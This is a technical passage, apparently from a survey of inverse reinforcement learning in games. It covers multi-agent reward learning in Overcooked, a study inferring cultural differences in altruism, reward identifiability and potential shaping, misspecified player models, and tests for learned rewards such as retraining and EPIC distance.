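Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique answer, because some may repeat others. If A and B both pick heads half the time, both equations reduce to $h = t$. The two kinds of win are then worth the same, but that value could be very large or zero. When the equations nearly repeat each other, small errors in the observed frequencies change the solution a lot. If B had picked heads 75% of the time instead of 80%, the solution would have been $h \approx 10.6$ and $t \approx 28.3$.

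When the solution is not unique, Liao and colleagues' method returns a set of weights that fit the observed play to within a tolerance. They tested it on simulated players who followed the equilibrium exactly. With two weights and a unique solution, the error in the payoffs shrank towards zero as the sample grew from 1,000 to a million choices. With six weights and no unique solution, the predicted play converged to the true play, but the payoffs did not converge to the true payoffs. Predicting these players' behaviour accurately was therefore no evidence that the payoffs were right.

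Liao and colleagues extended the result to games with many moves, where the same equations determine action values instead of payoffs. To get the reward, the learner subtracts the expected value of the next situation from the action value, as IQ-Learn does. This step also requires an estimate of the transitions. The reward at a move is unique only if the rank condition holds at that move and at every later one. In a small simulated game with six moves, increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 cut the error in predicted play by 66% but the error in the reward by only 41%.

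Some methods predict joint play without choosing a reward. In *Inverse Correlated Equilibrium for Matrix Games*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell assume that a shared signal, such as a traffic light, can recommend an action to each player. Their method finds a highly random pattern of play in which the players could gain no more by ignoring the signal than they could have in the recorded play, whatever the true reward is.

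The method was tested on Chicken, a game in which two drivers meet at a junction and each chooses to go or stop. In the recordings, exactly one of the two drivers went each time. The method predicted that both would stop 30% of the time and that they would crash about 4% of the time. This prediction meets the guarantee about incentives, but it includes two outcomes that never occurred in the recordings.

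### Learning a reward for every player

Games like *Overcooked* are harder to analyse because players can gain together. They can also have several equilibria. For example, one cook may carry onions while the other carries dishes, or the reverse, and recordings of play may mix the two arrangements.

Multi-agent AIRL, which Yu, Song and Ermon introduced in 2019, gives each player a separate reward network and discriminator. It trains all the policies together and assumes that each player follows a Boltzmann rule in response to the others. Haynam and colleagues keep a similar assumption but avoid discriminators. Their method, MAMQL, learns a value for each of a player's actions, averaged over what the other players are likely to do:

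$$\bar Q_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\big[Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})\big]$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions. If a cook values waiting at 10 when the partner brings a dish and at 2 otherwise, and the partner brings one 75% of the time, waiting is worth 8 on average. While the others' policies stay fixed, each player faces a one-player problem, so the method can use IQ-Learn's objective. It then fits a reward network for each player to these averaged values.

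Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL on *Overcooked* and on a grid game called Gems. In Gems, each player collects gems of their own colour for 1 point each. Purple gems are worth six times as much, but only when both players stand on purple gems at the same moment. The demonstrations came from trained programs. Average scores were as follows:

| Method | Gems, each player | *Overcooked*, both players |
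|---|---|---|
| Expert programs | 14.42 | 24.3 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 |
| IQ-Learn, given all players' actions | 11.45 | 8.48 |
| IQ-Learn, each player separately | 8.65 | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 |
| Multi-agent AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 |

In Gems, agents trained by IQ-Learn with all players' actions went only for purple gems. MAMQL's agents also picked up their own gems on the way, so they had learned to balance shared and private rewards. In *Overcooked*, MAMQL's agents served about two soups in every three games, and each soup earned the pair 20 points. The scores of zero are partly due to the difficulty of the test, since a soup took about 50 steps and the game lasted only 50.

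MAMQL's learned rewards were also much closer to the true ones than those of competing methods. However, Haynam and colleagues did not train new agents on MAMQL's rewards, and they note that people may have biases that the Boltzmann rule cannot capture.

With thousands of players, there are too many combinations of actions to list. Mean-field methods instead represent the other players by the proportion of them in each situation. They assume that each player responds well to these proportions and that the players' responses together reproduce them. Most also assume that everyone has the same reward. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) relax this last assumption in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*. They infer a hidden type from each recording, such as a taxi driver's preference for certain trips, and let the reward depend on it.

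### How much players value someone else's success

A player's reward may include another player's success. In the onion example, players who shared 20% of their onions had a fitted reward of −1.39 for sharing relative to cooking. This does not mean that they disliked helping. Suppose sharing an onion costs the cook $c$ points and earns the partner $b$ points, and the cook values each of the partner's points at $w$ of their own. With $\beta = 1$,

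$$wb - c = -1.39$$

If $c = 2$ and $b = 1$, then $w = 0.61$. If players give up 3 points by sharing, the same behaviour implies $w = 1.61$. A researcher therefore can't infer how much players care about a partner without knowing what they give up to help.

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of helping in human players. They wanted to know whether an AI system could learn a group's typical level of altruism by observing the group, instead of following one set of values for everyone.

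Their version of *Overcooked* has two separate kitchens side by side, and each cook earns 10 points for every soup they deliver. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right has to walk far to fetch them. The left cook can help by putting an onion on a "bridge" between the kitchens, but this leaves them less time to make their own soups.

The 300 participants all lived in the United States; 110 identified as Latino and 190 as White. Each played three one-minute rounds with a partner, without knowing it was a program. In rounds one and three, the participant had the easier kitchen, and the program called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In round two, the participant and the program swapped sides, and the program shared onions with a random half of the participants.

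In round one, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per delivered soup and White participants 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues had predicted a difference in this direction from earlier research on collectivism, but it was statistically significant only in round one. The groups overlapped a great deal, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. In an earlier version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing.

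Participants who received one minute of help from a partner in round two shared about twice as much in round three, while the others hardly changed, so the help had a clear effect on sharing.

### Fitting a reward to each group

To infer the participant's rewards, the team treated the partner as part of the environment. This suited the experiment because the partner was a program that followed fixed rules and could not adapt its strategy to the participant.

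They cut the round-one recordings into 2,958 traces, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. Only 476 traces (16%) ended in sharing. They then used deep maximum entropy IRL to fit one reward network to each group's traces and, for comparison, one to play that always shared and one to play that never did.

The network has 18 hand-made inputs. Fourteen describe the cook's position, direction and progress along the shortest path to the stove. The other four show whether an onion is on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, and whether each cook is holding one. The inputs leave out the scores, the calls for help and anything from earlier rounds, so the reward cannot depend directly on how far behind the partner is or whether the partner has been generous.

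The rewards fitted to both groups were high for onions in the pot. The reward fitted to Latino participants was higher than the other group's for an onion on the bridge and for the partner holding an onion. These values are consistent with wanting to help, but also with being curious about the bridge or wanting the calls for help to stop.

To compare the rewards, the team calculated a sharing ratio:

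$$\text{sharing ratio} = \frac{\text{average reward per step on sharing traces}}{\text{average reward per step on cooking traces}}$$

The ratio was highest for the reward fitted to constant sharing, followed by the rewards for Latino participants, White participants and play that never shared. The paper defines the ratio by applying the learned reward to traces of human play, so it measures how much reward the network assigns to sharing, not how often an agent shares. However, the caption to these results describes the ratios as computed from the trained agents' behaviour, and according to a University of Washington press release, the agent trained on Latino data "gave away more onions". The supplement shows one example of each group's agent, in which the Latino agent shares an onion and the White agent cooks one, but the team did not publish how often each agent shared.

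The two measures can give different results. If sharing earns slightly less than cooking in total, the ratio may be close to 1, yet an agent that maximises its reward will never share. Distance also affects the ratio. Suppose putting an onion down earns 1 point in either place and every other step earns nothing. A sharing trace of four steps then averages 0.25 points per step and a cooking trace of eight steps averages 0.125, so the ratio is 2. If the walks were equally long, the ratio would be 1, even though the player's values would be the same.

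The team first tested whether the rewards carry over by applying them to six new kitchens, which changed how far the cook had to walk to share an onion or cook it. The ratio was still higher for the Latino group's reward in all six, and both groups' ratios were fairly high in the three kitchens where sharing took fewer steps than cooking. But nobody had played in these kitchens, so there was no human sharing to compare the results with.

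### From onions to donations

The second test applied the rewards to a different task. At each of 100 steps, an agent decides whether to keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The first agent starts with 5 units and the other with 2. Each pays 1 unit in expenses per step, or 2 units with a probability of 20%. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the other receives 2.

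The agent's income averages about 1.25 units per step and its expenses about 1.2, so it has little to spare. The other agent's income averages only about 0.25, so it soon runs out of money without donations.

Oliveira and colleagues reused two of the learned values. They turned "onions in pot" into "I have the resource", with a weight of 1, and "other agent has onion" into "the other agent has the resource", with a weight $w$. They also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. The reward at each step is then

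$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{own balance} > 0] + w\,\mathbf{1}[\text{other's balance} > 0] - \mathbf{1}[\text{own balance} = 0]$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The value of $w$ was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

This reward only asks whether each agent has anything left. A donation to an agent that would have had money anyway gains nothing at that step, however poor that agent is. A donation that saves the other agent from zero gains $w$. Running out costs the donor 2, because it loses the reward of 1 and pays the penalty of 1. If donating raises the donor's risk of running out by $p$, it pays roughly when

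$$w > 2p$$

Looking one step ahead, this gives the following limits:

| Reward fitted to | $w$ | Donating pays if the added risk is below | Same limit without the added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play that never shares | 0 | Never pays | Never pays |
| White participants | 0.08 | 4% | 8% |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 13.5% | 27% |
| Play that always shares | 1 | 50% | 100% |

The agent with the Latino group's weight donated more often than the one with the White group's weight, as expected from these limits. The result held when the team doubled the length of the task or changed the probabilities of the expenses. Both agents tended to donate when they had plenty of money and the other agent had run out. The researchers chose rewards that depend only on whether a balance is above zero, which explains this apparent sensitivity to need.

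### Weighing the evidence

The donation test depends heavily on how the researchers matched the two tasks by hand, and they acknowledge that hand-made features can introduce bias. They matched "I have the resource" to onions in the pot, but another of the 18 inputs, whether the cook is holding an onion, seems closer and could have changed the relative weights. The test does show that an agent can act on a learned value in a new setting once someone has decided how the two settings correspond.

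It is also unclear how much IRL contributed, because the team did not compare its agents with cloned policies. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that supervised copying would also reproduce each group's average behaviour, but argue that a reward based on features can apply wherever those features recur. This is a good argument, but their experiments don't test it. A clone given the same relative positions might also have coped with the new kitchens. In the donation task, a researcher could have skipped IRL and set $w$ to each group's observed sharing rate, 0.24 and 0.14. The agent for the group that shared more would still have had more reason to donate.

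The difference between the groups may not be entirely cultural. Men made up 48% of the Latino group but only 22% of the White group, and men shared more. According to the supplement, gender had twice the effect of group. By a rough calculation, this imbalance could account for a quarter to a half of the gap in sharing. Latino participants still shared significantly more after the team controlled for gender, age and politics. But the team fitted the rewards to each group's traces without these controls, so the weights of 0.27 and 0.08 probably include some of the gender difference.

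Each reward also describes a group average. The standard deviations are larger than the averages, so some people shared far more than others, and a single reward for the whole group could be wrong for most of its members. An assistant that used it to guess what one Latino player wanted would be relying on a stereotype. The authors warn that a system that learns from a group could pick up the group's prejudices, and they suggest filtering what the system learns and does.

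Participants gave up very little by helping, since they received $2 whatever their score. Oliveira and colleagues note that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. Their other stated limitations are the simple game, the single kind of altruism and the lack of data on what participants thought of their partner.

The most direct check would be to have Latino and White participants play the donation game, which the researchers propose as future work. If people's donations did not match the agents', they write, the AI would be "culturally misaligned". An earlier study by the anthropologist Lee Cronk suggests that generosity might not carry over from one game to another. Maasai men in that study played a standard trust game differently when it was described in terms of a local tradition of gift-giving.

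## What the play leaves undetermined

The reward fitted to each group of cooks was one of many that would have explained the same onion-sharing, and more recordings would not have settled which was right. Even if a researcher knew the exact probability of every action in every situation the player meets, many different rewards would still fit. Choosing the wrong one often does no harm if a new agent plays the same game, but it can do a lot of harm if the game changes.

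### Rewards that explain the same play

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the player's. A learner can rule out this reward by assuming the player is Boltzmann-rational, because such a player would act at random with nothing to gain. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so perfect play looks the same whether a soup earns 20 points or 200.

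Potential shaping is a less obvious change. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each move:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a game of $T$ moves, the additions cancel except at the ends:

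$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final situation has a potential of zero, every route from the same start gains or loses the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the best route stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any change to the reward apart from potential shaping and multiplying by a positive number can alter the best policy in some game.

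In one particular game, more changes to the reward leave the player's behaviour unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what different kinds of data leave undetermined. If the player is perfect, the learner can assign any value to each situation and still find a reward that fits, as long as the same actions come out best. If the player is Boltzmann-rational, the data leave much less undetermined, mainly potential shaping. A player who makes mistakes therefore reveals more than a perfect one, but only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula and there is enough play to measure how often they occur.

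Comparisons likewise determine the reward for every move that can occur in the game, if people compare every possible pair of snippets and make errors at the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Error-free answers reveal only the order of the snippets. T-REX learns less than the full set of comparisons would reveal, since it mostly compares snippets of equal length.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count what is missing for a maximum entropy player. With $n$ situations and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The action probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so the play supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which is five-sixths of the total for a cook with six actions. The missing $n$ numbers are the values of the situations. For any values $v(s)$ at all, exactly one reward fits the play:

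$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on randomness, which earlier formulas set to 1. Setting every value to zero gives the clone's log-probabilities as the reward, as if the player considered only the current move.

Play also leaves rewards undetermined in situations the player never enters. If a perfect player always walks past a cave, a reward of 1,000 for something inside can still fit the play, provided that stepping into the cave carries a penalty of more than 1,000. An agent using those inferred rewards would go straight for the 1,000 if it started a new level inside the cave.

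### How a harmless change becomes harmful

Suppose a player stands in a hall with a red button and a green one. Red leads to room L and green to room R. Leaving either room ends the game. Leaving L earns a reward of 1 and leaving R earns none, with no discounting, so the player presses red.

Now add a potential of 10 to room L. Entering L pays 10, and leaving it pays $1 - 10 = -9$, so the total is still 1. Because red always leads to L, the learner cannot tell a bonus for entering L from a bonus for pressing red. Suppose it attaches the bonus to the button, and someone then swaps the buttons:

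| Game and reward | Total for red | Total for green | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, true reward | 1 | 0 | Red, to L |
| Original, shaped reward | 10 − 9 = 1 | 0 | Red, to L |
| Swapped, true reward | 0 | 1 | Green, to L |
| Swapped, shaped reward | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 − 9 = −9 | Red, to R |

In the swapped game, an agent trained on the shaped reward goes to R and earns nothing. If the learner had attached the bonus to entering L, green would have earned $10 - 9 = 1$ and the agent would have chosen correctly. AIRL avoids this particular error because its reward depends only on the situation.

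Pressing red never led to R in the original game, so no recording constrains the reward for that event. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's results differ between the old game and the new one, a reward that fits the old play perfectly can have any average value in the new game. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads. It shows only that a learner could choose a bad reward. One that prefers small or simple rewards may never do so, but the recordings don't prevent it.

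### Watching play under different rules

A recording made after the swap would have exposed the error. Let $b$ be how much more the player values pressing red than green, and $d$ how much more they value leaving L than leaving R. In the original game, red is worth $b + d$ more than green. After the swap, it is worth $b - d$ more. If a Boltzmann player with $\beta = 1$ presses red 73% of the time before the swap and 27% after it, then

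$$b + d = 1, \qquad b - d = -1$$

so $b = 0$ and $d = 1$, and the player cares about the rooms and not the buttons. The shaped reward has $b = 10$ and $d = -9$. It satisfies the first equation but predicts a difference of 19 after the swap, so the player would almost always press red.

A less patient player with the same reward would also give a second equation. With a discount factor of 0.5, red is worth $b + 0.5d$ more in the original game.

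Cao and colleagues prove the general result that if two maximum entropy players share a reward but have different discount factors or face different transitions, their policies determine the reward up to an added constant, provided the two settings differ enough. They differ enough when a set of linear equations for the two players' values has only one solution, apart from constants. If the equations nearly repeat each other, small errors in the measured policies cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for two such players, with a separate version for players who differ only in their discount factor.

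Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies experiments in which the experimenter chooses the environments. If the experimenter can present any environment, a small number is enough to remove the ambiguity that comes from too little variety. When the choice is restricted, picking each new environment for how much it should reveal works nearly as well as the best possible selection. Game developers are unusually well placed to use these results because they can edit levels.

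Varying the players' patience is less practical, because recordings don't show a player's discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested what happens when the learner has to guess it. With only two demonstrators in a toy game, the researchers found a reward that reproduced both policies for every pair of discount factors they tried. About 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. With their full sets of demonstrators, they could fit a reward only by using the correct discount factors.

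### Telling a goal from a mistake

These theorems assume that the learner knows how the player turns a goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A reward produces no behaviour by itself. A planner $p$ has to turn the reward $R$ into a policy, $\pi = p(R)$. The planner includes all of the player's skill, biases and mistakes.
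2. Suppose the learner already knows $\pi$ perfectly, in every situation. Watching the player for longer then adds nothing.
3. For any reward whatever, there is a planner that produces $\pi$ from it, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. So every reward fits.
4. The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes out the planner and the reward.
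5. Running the planner on the reward gives $\pi$, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. Some absurd pairs are almost that simple. One combines a reward of zero with the planner that always outputs $\pi$. Another pays 1 for whatever the player does and 0 for anything else, and its planner looks only at the next reward. A third reverses the signs of that reward and has a planner that seeks the lowest reward.
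6. The same reversal works on the correct explanation. A player who pursues $R$ with planner $p$ behaves exactly like one who has the reward $-R$ and a planner that treats every reward as its negative. The two descriptions are about equally long.
7. An explanation that people would accept has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. This information is not in $\pi$, so the explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones.

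A preference for simplicity therefore favours absurd explanations over reasonable ones, and it cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. The learner could conclude that the tomato cook likes tomato soup, that the cook wants points and is confused about tomatoes, or that the cook hates tomato soup and is very bad at avoiding it. Observing the cook in new kitchens would not help, because the planner can include a different confusion for each one.

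Steps 5 and 7 are the most open to dispute. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation takes one character. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any sensible language can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in a short program. They don't prove step 7, but they offer as evidence that judgements of what counts as irrational vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple rule for making them. If someone did find one, step 6 would still hold.

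They illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house, and only a pair of tens would give Bob a better hand. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and think Bob is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he does hold them. Her call fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand. An observer could learn more from a hand in which Alice knew Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she uses such knowledge sensibly.

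Inference must start from some assumption of this kind, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. People often agree about what others want, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. The Boltzmann model is also a normative assumption, and it excludes the reversed planner because it assumes that better actions are more likely. Asking the cook about tomatoes also works, if the learner assumes that the answer is honest. IRL is still usable, but its results are only as good as the normative assumption, which cannot be justified from the recordings.

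### When the player model is wrong

Every model of a player is partly wrong, so we need to know which errors do damage. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that a player follows one model while the learner assumes another. They call the learner's model robust to this error if the inferred reward is guaranteed to have the same best policies as the true one.

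The assumption of perfect play is not robust to any error. The Boltzmann model is much more robust, and tolerates any player who tries every action sometimes and picks the best ones most often. Someone who picks the best action 60% of the time, whatever is at stake, would mislead the learner about how much things are worth but not about what is best to do. Real players can break this condition too. A cook who habitually takes the long way round picks a worse action most of the time, as does a player who pauses so often that "do nothing" is their most frequent action.

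Under a stricter standard, the inferred reward must also rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. To meet it, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about $\beta$, and the maximum causal entropy model only about the weight on randomness.

No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transitions. In the two-room example, a learner that assumes no discounting cannot rule out a potential of 100 on room R, which adds 100 to the reward for entering R and subtracts 100 for leaving. If the true discount factor is 0.99, going to R is worth $100 - 99 = 1$ under this reward and going to L is worth 0.99, so an agent would choose R. A smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect if the potential is larger.

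Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would still give nearly correct policies, but left the question open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) found that no such guarantee exists for models whose predicted behaviour is unchanged by potential shaping, even if the inferred reward only has to be close to the true one. Again, this is a worst case. A learner that penalises large rewards would be unlikely to choose a potential of 100. If the learner can assign reward to only one kind of move, potential shaping is impossible and this problem disappears.

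#### False beliefs about the game

A player may also be wrong about the transitions. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that a player who plays badly is acting well under the transitions they imagine. They first have the player attempt tasks whose goals the learner knows, and fit the transitions that best explain the player's actions. The learner then uses these transitions to infer the player's goals in new tasks.

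Observing play on one known task is usually not enough to infer what a player expects each action to do. If the player always heads for the same target, the learner can explain all of the player's choices by supposing that the player expects every action to lead there. Observing play with several known targets rules out this explanation. It also helps to assume that the player expects only outcomes that some action in the real game could produce.

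In a simulated grid world, maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the goals of players with false beliefs when it assumed they knew the rules. It learned accurate rewards when the players' beliefs were fitted first. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than random but much worse than fitting the beliefs first, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

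Reddy and colleagues then studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. The fitted beliefs described a slower game than the real one. When a program replaced each keypress with the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7. This is good evidence that the fitted model was useful, but it may not describe the players' beliefs, because people who understood the physics but reacted slowly would also play better in a slower game. The human study also used known landing sites, so it did not test whether the method can infer what people want.

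#### Players who are still learning

Most player models assume that a player's policy stays the same, but a new player's early moves are mostly attempts to find out what works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses two kinds of improving player.

For one kind of player, the only assumption is that their average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do well by predicting that the player's latest action in each situation is the best one. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much better that action is than the alternative, because a player who has found the best action may keep repeating it whether the alternative is slightly worse or disastrous.

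The other kind is a Boltzmann player whose estimates of the action values approach the true ones. Such a player keeps making mistakes at rates that depend on how much value each mistake loses. An observer who knows $\beta$ can count how often the player takes each action and recover the differences in value with an average error that shrinks over time.

### Keeping every reward that fits

Most methods deal with the ambiguity by returning one reward and discarding the rest. A method can instead return the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the play under the assumed player model. In the coin corridor, suppose the learner considers only nonnegative weights for the coin and the right-hand end that add up to 1. All of them fit the demonstrations. If the buttons swap functions, every reward in the set still leads to the right-hand end, so an agent can act without knowing which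 one is true. If the coin moves to the left, different rewards lead to different places, so the agent needs a rule for choosing among them.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing rules into three groups. In the corridor, where reaching the correct end is worth 0.81 at the start, they work out as follows:

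| Rule | What the agent does when the coin moves left | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Use any reward that fits | Goes left or right, depending on the reward it happened to get | 0.81 |
| Minimise the largest possible loss | Picks a direction at random, with equal chances | 0.405 |
| Maximise the average return over the set | Has no preference, since both directions average 0.405 | 0.81 if it always goes the same way |

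The second rule can be too cautious, and it is hard to compute in larger games. Lazzati and Metelli prefer the third. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average return over the set equals its return under the average reward, or centroid. The agent therefore has to solve the game only once, with the centroid as its reward.

The average depends on how the learner weights the rewards. Treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely favours some policies before the learner has seen any play, even though it looks neutral. Suppose one button ends the game and another leads to a room with two more buttons, either of which ends it. If each button's reward is a random number between −1 and 1, going to the room is the better choice about 64% of the time, because the player can then pick the better of two buttons. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose weights that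 make every policy equally likely in advance, derive a formula for the resulting centroid, and give an algorithm that estimates it from recordings alone.

The centroid of a set of rewards is their average, so it may not match any player's goal. If half the rewards favour tomato soup and half favour onion soup, an agent trained on the average will treat the two as equally good, even though every reward in the set favours one over the other.

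Adding demonstrators can shrink the set of candidate rewards. If each comes with a limit on how far they fall short of optimal play, as in the method of Kim and colleagues, adding one can never enlarge the set. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator tries actions that nobody had recorded and has a strict enough limit. With enough variety among demonstrators, the set can come close to the one an optimal player would have given, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. But if a limit is too low, the learner may discard the true reward.

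A reward that is the same everywhere always stays in the set of candidate rewards, because every demonstrator does as well as possible under it. A program that accepts any reward in the set may return this useless one, so Kim and colleagues add criteria for choosing among them.

A researcher can also use disagreement within the set to choose which game to record next. In the corridor, that is a game with the coin on the left.

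## Testing a learned reward and spotting its failures

Many rewards fit the same play, so a good fit is weak evidence that a method has found the right one. Games allow further tests, but the ones that are easiest to run are also the least informative.

### Retraining a new agent

Researchers usually test a learned reward by reporting the true score of the policy trained alongside it, as Tucker and colleagues did for Catcher and Enduro. This score measures imitation rather than the quality of the reward, because the policy can play well even if the final reward is useless by itself, as it is in GAIL.

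The retraining test checks the learned reward itself. The researcher freezes it, trains a new agent on it from random starting values and measures that agent's true score. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue that a method whose rewards fail this test has learned only a policy and used the reward as a training aid.

The two tests can give very different results. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, ran both in the small maze that Fu and colleagues had used to test AIRL. Scores closer to zero are better:

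| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | New agent, same maze | New agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, situation-only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, unrestricted | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's own policies played almost perfectly, but its frozen rewards were close to useless for training new agents. This conflicts with Fu and colleagues' finding that new agents trained on the situation-only reward consistently reached the goal. Zhang and colleagues blame such failures on unstable reinforcement learning. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the same training worked well on the true reward and on the one learned from comparisons. Gleave and colleagues suggest that AIRL's rewards were reasonable for the moves its own policy made but not for the different moves an agent makes when starting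 from scratch.

McKinney and colleagues found a similar pattern with rewards learned from comparisons on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the first agent ran better, but new agents trained on the frozen reward did worse. This is probably because a skilled agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward network learns little about a new agent's clumsy running.

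Another test used a grid with two rooms, in which the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first agents rarely left that room, and the reward network sometimes gave high rewards to places outside it. About half of the new agents then did substantially worse than the first ones, and some scored almost nothing. Averaging five reward networks reduced these false rewards, and every new agent did at least as well as its predecessor. The first agents' scores hardly changed, so the usual test would not have shown the improvement.

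When a new agent fails, either the reward or the training may be at fault. To find out which, the researcher can compare the learned reward the failed agent earns with the learned reward a good player's recording earns. If the agent earns more, the reward scores bad play above good play. If it earns less, the training did not find the play that scores highest.

### Changing the game

A learned reward can pass the retraining test and still be wrong about situations that don't arise in the original game. Suppose a cook likes tomato soup best, then onion soup, then no soup, but the learned reward ranks no soup above onion soup. An agent trained on that reward makes tomato soup while there are tomatoes, but stands idle when they run out instead of making onion soup.

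A transfer test changes the levels or the rules, trains a new agent there with the learned reward held fixed, and measures the agent's true score. The change must make rival rewards lead to different behaviour. In the coin corridor, moving the coin can expose a reward for reaching the right-hand end, but swapping the buttons cannot.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A researcher who knows the true reward can also compare it with the learned one, without training an agent. Potential shaping and a change of scale can make equivalent rewards look very different, so subtracting one from the other doesn't work. Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) to remove both differences.

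The first stage removes shaping. It replaces the reward for each move with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are situations and $A$ is an action, all drawn at random and independently. If shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, the first average subtracts $\gamma\Phi(s')$, the second adds back $\Phi(s)$, and the remaining constants cancel.

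Suppose a player moves between a hall and a vault, or stays put, and every step that ends in the vault earns 1. Add a potential of 10 to the vault, with $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Either one after the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hall to vault | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Vault to hall | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Vault to vault | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The shaped reward averages 5 over moves out of the hall, −5 over moves out of the vault, and 0 over all four moves. The new value for going from the hall to the vault is therefore $10 + 0.9 \times (-5) - 5 - 0 = 0.5$.

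The second stage calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves, and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. In the example it is 0, but it would be 0.38 without the first stage.

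Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards limits how much true reward an agent can lose by following the best policy for the learned one. This holds even if the rules change, provided that the moves used to measure the distance cover those the policies make. To show why coverage matters, they built a reward identical to the true one except for a larger reward at a false goal on the far side of the maze wall. Measured on random play, which rarely reaches that goal, its distance from the true reward was only 0.017, compared with 0.069 for the reward learned from comparisons. Yet agents trained on the built reward scored −30.4. When measured on a mixture of random and expert play, its distance rose to 0.397.

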